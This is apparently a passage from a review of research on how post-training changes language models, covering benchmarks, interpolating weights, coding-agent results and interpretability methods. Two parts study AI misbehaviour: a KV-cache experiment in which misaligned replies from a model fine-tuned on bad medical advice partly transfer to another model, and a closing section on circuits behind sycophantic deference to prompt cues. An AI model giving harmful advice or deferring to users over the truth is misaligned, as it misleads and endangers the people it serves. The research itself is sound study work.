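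Most benchmarks add to the problem by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 20% chance of being right has a higher expected score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that developers will keep damaging calibration until they measure it alongside accuracy.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt might list several news headlines labelled "positive" or "negative" and end with an unlabelled one. To test how post-training affects learning from such examples, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, blended the parameters of base and chat models:

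$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the chat model. They call anything in between partial adaptation, which requires no training, only the two sets of parameters. They tried nine values of λ for each of 18 open-weight models, on 21 tasks such as classifying text, extracting names and answering questions. Every prompt included solved examples.

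| Model | Base | Chat | Best blend | λ of best blend | Change in chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 0.625 | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |

The last column compares the blend with the full chat model on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. A blend was better at learning from examples than both the base model and the chat model in 17 of the 18 cases, and the base model was best in the other. The blends beat the better of the two models by at most 2.5 points, and part of that gain may be luck, because the researchers picked the best of nine values of λ on the same tasks that they report. Luck is less likely to explain why performance peaked below λ = 1 in all 18 cases.

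On the unblended scores, the base model beat the chat model in nine of the 18 pairs and lost in the other nine. Post-training lowered scores mostly in older releases, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and the first Mistral, while the chat versions from Llama 3.1 onwards did better than their base models. For this ability, the alignment tax seems to have shrunk or turned into a gain.

A milder blend can keep most of the chat quality. When the drop in win rate is limited to 1% of its original value, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters still gains 5.9% on the tasks with examples, and Llama 3.3 gains 1.7%. İrsoy and colleagues suggest that blending may add less to Llama 3.3 because Meta had already averaged several checkpoints to make it.

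### Gains on long coding tasks

The largest gains appear in tasks that take many steps. Qin and colleagues compared two base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. For each task, a model has to explore the code, edit it, run tests and submit a solution.

| Percentage | Qwen3.5 base | Qwen3.5 post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
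|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved in one attempt | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Model tested its changes | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Model submitted a solution | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| No change to the code at the end | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The base models already edited code and ran tests in most attempts. They were much worse at reacting to a failed test and at finishing. Learning to predict text is unlikely to make a model do either reliably, since a log of someone's work can plausibly continue with another look at the same file.

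The base and post-trained models ran under different set-ups, so the gaps between them do not exactly measure the effect of post-training. The base models continued a plain-text log whose first three steps came from another model, and the software gave them a hint if they repeated an action or submitted nothing. The post-trained models used a standard chat-based set-up without this help. This help favours the base models, but they are also very sensitive to format. On 100 of the tasks, the Qwen base model solved 33% with the log format the researchers chose and 4% with JSON, a strict data format.

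Giving the base models repeated attempts shows how much of the gain from post-training is reliability. The Qwen base model solved 56.2% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, more than its post-trained version solved in a single attempt, but it solved only 67 of the 500 tasks all eight times. For Qwen, post-training may mostly have made existing skills more reliable, which matters a good deal to a user who can't tell which of eight solutions is right. The MiMo base model reached 59.4% with eight attempts, well short of the 74.0% that its post-trained version solved in one, so post-training enabled MiMo to solve tasks that the base model had failed every time.

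### Keeping both kinds of behaviour

OpenAI added pretraining text to post-training, while *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds post-training data to pretraining. In four training pipelines, models given this data early forgot less of both their pretraining and their post-training when fine-tuned again, and they learned the new task better. The models had only 135 million parameters, so the size of the benefit for a commercial model is unknown. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly adds synthetic data meant to encourage aligned behaviour, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities.

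Another approach is to train on the model's own replies. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT and attributes this to its use of the model's own replies. Reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among replies the model already produces, whereas SFT moves it towards text from other sources. Replies from a slightly older version of the model also help, and they take less compute to produce. The Olmo 3 results fit this explanation, since the steepest loss of variety came from SFT on other models' replies. However, InstructGPT's score on SQuADv2 fell from 65.9 after SFT alone to 52.0 after reinforcement learning, so training on the model's own replies does not protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

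A model's internal information about confidence seems to survive post-training. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in base models that tracks confidence, and used it to raise or lower the confidence that the instruction-tuned versions stated. Adjusting stated confidence to match the model's internal signal of accuracy reduced calibration error on mathematics problems in every model tested.

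Developers can also reward variety directly. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics narrowed the range of answers even on problems the model had never solved. Those problems give the model no reward to learn from, so the narrowing must have spread from the solved ones. To counteract it, they added a bonus that depends on N, the number of times the model has already given the same answer to the same question:

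$$b = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right) - b_0$$

When $b_0$ is 0.5, a new answer earns +0.5, an answer the model has given four times earns nothing, and one it has given 16 times loses 0.25. If every attempt at a problem is correct, the method switches off the bonus so that training does not penalise correct answers. A second version penalises repeated answers within one group of attempts.

On four sets of competition problems, both versions beat standard reinforcement learning in nearly every comparison, whether the model had one attempt or 32. Without the subtracted $b_0$, the bonus helped during training but not consistently on new problems. Accuracy and variety can therefore improve together, at least in mathematics. There, a program can tell two answers apart, and the models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average. Requests for stories or opinions have no such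 short list of answers, and the corrected reward of GX-Chen and colleagues had mixed results in open-ended chat.

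## Measurements inside the network

In several of the training experiments, a model that had lost a behaviour regained it after very little further training, so the ability had probably survived inside the network. Researchers can look for such abilities directly in open-weight models, because they can record and replace every number the network computes.

### Four tools and what they can prove

All four tools use the model's internal states. A state, written h, is the vector that represents a token after a given layer.

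Researchers build a linear probe by collecting the states h for many texts, such as true and false statements, and fitting weights w so that w·h is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the states contain information about truth. This evidence is correlational, since the rest of the network may not use that information.

Activation patching tests whether differences in internal states cause differences in a model's answers. Researchers run two versions of a model on the same prompt, copy the first version's states at one layer and some positions into the second, and let the second finish. If the second version's answer changes, the difference between those states caused the change. But by that layer, attention has already moved information from earlier positions into later ones, so patching shows which positions hold the difference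 at that layer, not which computation produced it. Model stitching, which puts the lower layers of one version under the upper layers of another, amounts to patching all positions at once.

Steering is also a causal test. Researchers usually subtract the average state without a behaviour from the average state with it, and add a multiple α of the resulting direction v while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

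If the behaviour becomes more frequent, adding v can cause it, but the model may ordinarily produce it in some other way. Adding a large enough vector in any direction can also disturb the output, so a good experiment also tests random vectors of the same length as v.

A crosscoder is a dictionary of features that researchers learn from a base and a chat model together. Leaving out constant terms, it approximates the states of both models as

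$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The number $f_j$ measures how active feature j is, and is zero for most features at any given token. The base and chat models share this number, but each has its own vector $d_j$. If a feature's vector in the base model is zero, the feature should belong to the chat model alone. The dictionary only describes patterns in the models' states. To learn what a feature causes, researchers need to insert it into a model and measure the output.

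### A judgment that post-training made worse

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock used probes, patching and steering to find out whether post-training changes the information in a model's states or how the model turns that information into an answer. He tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Apertus families, and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries.

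Each text received a score, the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". If A is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, the sensitivity is

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A sensitivity of 0 means chance, 1 means that the AI text scores higher 76% of the time, and −1 means 24%. The table compares probes with the models' own answers to the same plain prompt. The figures for answers are averages over the six models.

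| | Probes (median) | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper passages | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The models' internal states contained the information, but their answers reflected little of it. A general tendency to answer "human" can't explain the negative values, because it would lower every text's score equally. Some models must have treated typical features of human writing as signs of AI.

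Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version, with an average change of −0.34. Across three different wordings of the prompt, the average change was −0.29, but sensitivity fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. Sensitivity therefore declines on average, but not reliably for any single model. A user might not have noticed the decline, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model preferred the same answer for more than 95% of the texts.

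The missed cues were simple, since a classifier based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages in this collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suspects that the models reflect an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal, but could not test this.

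Post-training also changed how strongly the models responded to a fact in the prompt. If the prompt gives the share of AI texts as 80% instead of 20%, the odds that a text is AI-written, before reading it, rise from 1:4 to 4:1. An ideal judge's log-odds would therefore rise by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models' log-odds rose by 6 to 51% of that amount, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The size of the increase from post-training depended on the wording, and part of it came from the models giving more extreme probabilities in general.

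### A judgment that post-training repaired

The German texts are confidential or under copyright, so other researchers cannot repeat the authorship tests exactly. Laubrock therefore also used public pairs of true and false statements with a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The highest measurable sensitivity was 4.54, a score that means a model ordered practically every pair correctly.

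| | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 Think, 7 billion | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training fixed four models' answers, left one model's unchanged and made another's slightly worse. The evidence is weaker for the two Gemma models because their base versions rarely gave either of the two answer words.

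A second probe suggests what went wrong in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. When trained on plain statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") and applied to negated ones, it labeled true statements false and false ones true. It had learned to detect whether the city and country match, regardless of the "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe classified most negated statements correctly.

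Post-training barely changed most models' answers on statements about various facts without negation. The base models' answers were already close to what a probe could extract from their states. Post-training therefore helped where a base model failed to use information in its states, but did little where that information was limited.

### Swapping layers and states

Laubrock stitched together layers from base and SFT versions of the same model and found that the early layers determined whether sensitivity fell. This suggests that post-training does more than adjust how a model words its output, which should depend mainly on the last layers. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a sensitivity of 0.43 and the SFT model −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model reached 0.59, while the opposite hybrid fell to −0.50. In OLMo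 2, the first six SFT layers were enough to produce the full decline.

The first layers thus carried the change, but the hybrids sometimes did better or worse than both of the models they came from. Stitching can create effects of its own, so it doesn't prove that the early layers compute the difference.

Patching then traced the change at layer 16 to the states for the question and answer cue that follow the text. Replacing these states in the Apertus SFT model with the base model's raised its sensitivity to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. Replacing the states for the text itself left sensitivity near chance, at −0.11. Giving the base model the SFT model's states for the question and answer cue lowered its sensitivity to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. In Apertus, but not in OLMo 2, the states for the text also accounted for part of the difference up to layer 12.

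The repair of negated statements arose at different token positions in different models. In OLMo 2, patching the SFT model's states for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. The transfer also worked when the question came after the statement, so SFT had changed how the model represents a negated sentence before it reads the question. In Apertus, patching the statement's states transferred at most 23% of the repair, while patching the states after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. By about the middle of the network, the positions after the statement carried the repair in all four models that Laubrock patched.

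Steering gave some direct evidence of reversed judgments. In 6 of 17 authorship tests, pushing the model's final state towards its average for AI text made the model more likely to answer "human", and did so more strongly than nearly all control directions. Because there were 17 tests with 100 controls each, none of these results is conclusive alone.

### What 2,000 labelled examples did

The original SFT data for OLMo 2 and Apertus contained thousands of requests to judge whether a statement is true, but a search found none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. To test whether such data could explain the opposite changes, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of its original SFT conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of German news articles. Some runs used correct labels, some used random labels, and some used the label "AI" for the more formal texts, regardless of who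 wrote them.

| Sensitivity of answers | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels | Formality labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.35 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on three kinds of text but pushed their answers on chat messages below chance, probably because features typical of AI-written news can also be typical of human chat. To check this, Laubrock fitted a probe to the base model's internal representations of news articles, before this training, and applied it to the chat messages. The probe's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, and 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels.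 Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences from the news predicted the correct-label models' answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. The training seems to have connected the answer to information that the base model already represented, even where that information was misleading.

This is causal evidence that a small amount of training data can set the direction of a judgment. It doesn't identify what caused the decline after the official SFT. The run without added judgments used only 2% of the original conversations and did not reproduce that decline.

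### Features found only in the chat model

Researchers can use a crosscoder to search for changes without choosing a particular judgment to look for. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) used one to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its unreleased base model. Out of one million features in the middle layer, four to five thousand belonged only to the base model and about as many only to the chat model. Almost all shared features had similar vectors in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposed vectors, which may mean the chat model uses an old concept in a new way.

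The result suggests that post-training leaves most concepts in place, but Lindsey and colleagues call it preliminary and could not interpret most of the features exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on many tokens and to mix several meanings.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the original method also labels many shared features as exclusive to the chat model. Its training penalises the length of every feature vector, so if a concept is weak in the base model, training may shrink its base vector to zero even though the base model still represents it. The dictionary may also describe one concept with different features in the two models. When they compared the base and chat versions of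 the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model had one of these problems.

Dropping the penalty and keeping only the most active features in each batch of text fixed most of this. The new chat-only features were easier to interpret. One responded when the user stated something false, and several responded to different reasons for refusing. Another was more than three times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?"

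To test whether chat features cause the chat model's behavior, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's middle-layer states and ran the chat model's upper layers on the result. They measured how much the predictions still differed from the chat model's. Over nine tokens near the start of the reply, adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features reduced this difference by 50%, and adding the less specific half reduced it by 6%.

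About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's tokens. Using the chat model's states at only those tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, closed the gap at least as well as using the more specific half of the features. A large part of what post-training adds to this model is therefore at these tokens, though a considerable part is not. The method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations.

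### The template as a switch

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested how much the template affects what chat models write about themselves. Eight pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters answered prompts such as "What does it feel like to be you?" Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each reply denied having feelings or abilities ("I'm just a language model") or described an inner experience ("I feel").

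| Share of replies | Base model | Chat model without template | Chat model with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claimed experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The first two columns use the same plain text, so the change in parameters accounts for 24 points of the rise in disclaimers. Adding the template accounts for another 17. Claims of experience became more common with the new parameters, then almost vanished when the template was added.

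In three of the chat models, Maczan computed a steering direction from states with and without disclaimers. Adding this direction without the template raised the disclaimer rate from 28 to 50% in Qwen2.5, from 33 to 53% in Llama 3.1 and from 52 to 75% in Gemma 2. With the template alone, the rates were 40, 52 and 75%. Steering can therefore reproduce the template's effect, but this doesn't prove that the template works through the same direction. The control failed in Qwen, where a random direction lowered the rate by 25 points and subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered it by only 10, so the subtraction result for that model is weak evidence.

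A chat model's statement that it has no feelings is poor evidence about the model, because changing a few formatting tokens can change the answer.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) found a possible reason the template has so much influence. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on 12 narrow tasks, then had the unmodified models generate replies from the fine-tuned models' stored values.

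Habits such as replying in German mostly transferred this way, as did some of the harmful behaviour of a Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned replies 7.2% of the time. The unmodified model gave them 4.8% of the time with the stored values and never without them. Skills such as extracting records into a strict data format mostly failed to transfer.

The largest jumps came at a few tokens of the system message and the template. These tokens were the same in every training example, so training could link general behavior to them. The experiments used a light form of fine-tuning that adds small adapters, and the pattern was weaker when the researchers updated all parameters. Laubrock's prompts had no template, yet much of the change still occurred after the text. The important positions may be wherever the prompt states the task, whether in role markers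 or in ordinary words.

### Attention to instructions

Attention weights are easy to record, but a high weight doesn't show that a token matters, because the token's effect also depends on the information the head takes from it. Suppose one token gets a weight of 0.9, and its information would raise an answer's score by 0.1 at a weight of 1. Another token gets a weight of 0.1, and its information would raise the score by 5 at a weight of 1. The first token then adds 0.09 to the score and the second adds 0.5. Later layers may also cancel what a head adds or leave it unused.

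This limits an early comparison, *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The study gave LLaMA and its fine-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna, sentences from science articles, with or without a request to translate or paraphrase them. On plain sentences, fine-tuning changed attention little, except in the larger Vicuna. Adding a request changed how all the models distributed attention within the sentence. This effect faded in LLaMA's deeper layers but grew in those of the fine-tuned models. Adding five random words instead of a request did not have this effect, so the extra text alone does not explain it. But the study averaged attention weights over all heads and did not test whether the change affected the output.

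Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, selected heads by their effect on the model's answers instead. They used about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and prompted the model with either solved examples or an instruction. For each head, they recorded its average output while the model performed the task. They then inserted this output into a run whose prompt did not reveal the task and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

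Seven of the 20 most effective heads for instructions were also among the 20 most effective for examples in Llama 3.2 3B, and four were in Llama 3.1 8B. These numbers were the same in the base and chat versions. But the heads used only for instructions were several layers deeper than the heads for examples in the base models, and at about the same depth in the chat models.

Adding up the average outputs of the 20 instruction heads gives a vector that represents the task. When Davidson and colleagues added it to a prompt with no instruction, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Vectors from chat models gave nearly the same accuracy in some of their base models, but did not help the base versions of Llama 3.2. In OLMo 2, the vectors became more effective after SFT and again after DPO, and the final reinforcement learning stage added little. Base models thus already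 have the parts that carry out these simple tasks, and post-training mainly improves how an instruction activates them.

### How superficial the changes are

The superficial alignment hypothesis is well supported for what a model represents about the text it reads. Laubrock trained authorship probes on a base model and applied them to its post-trained version, and vice versa. At the positions of the text, average sensitivity fell by at most 0.15. Many of these probes were already at their maximum, which makes the test easy to pass, but the result was similar for the chat messages, where the probes were below their maximum. At the position of the answer, the drop reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper layers.

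The hypothesis explains the other findings less well. Apertus's judgments changed with its first eight layers, and OLMo 2 represented negated sentences differently after SFT. A model that starts to process "not" correctly, or to misclassify human writing as AI writing, has changed in more than format and style, even if the change required no new knowledge.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) describes a similar mixture for cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. The attention heads that make a model follow these cues already exist after pretraining. A little general assistant training activates them in chat format, and in two public pipelines the final reinforcement learning stage strengthened their effect. Swapping the attention parts of six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after that stage moved each checkpoint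 most of the way to the other's behaviour.

This partly answers whether base models would also defer to users. Models learn the mechanism in pretraining, and post-training determines when and how strongly it operates. The swaps used one pair of 7- to 8-billion-parameter models per pipeline, mostly on multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that sycophancy in long conversations has the same source.
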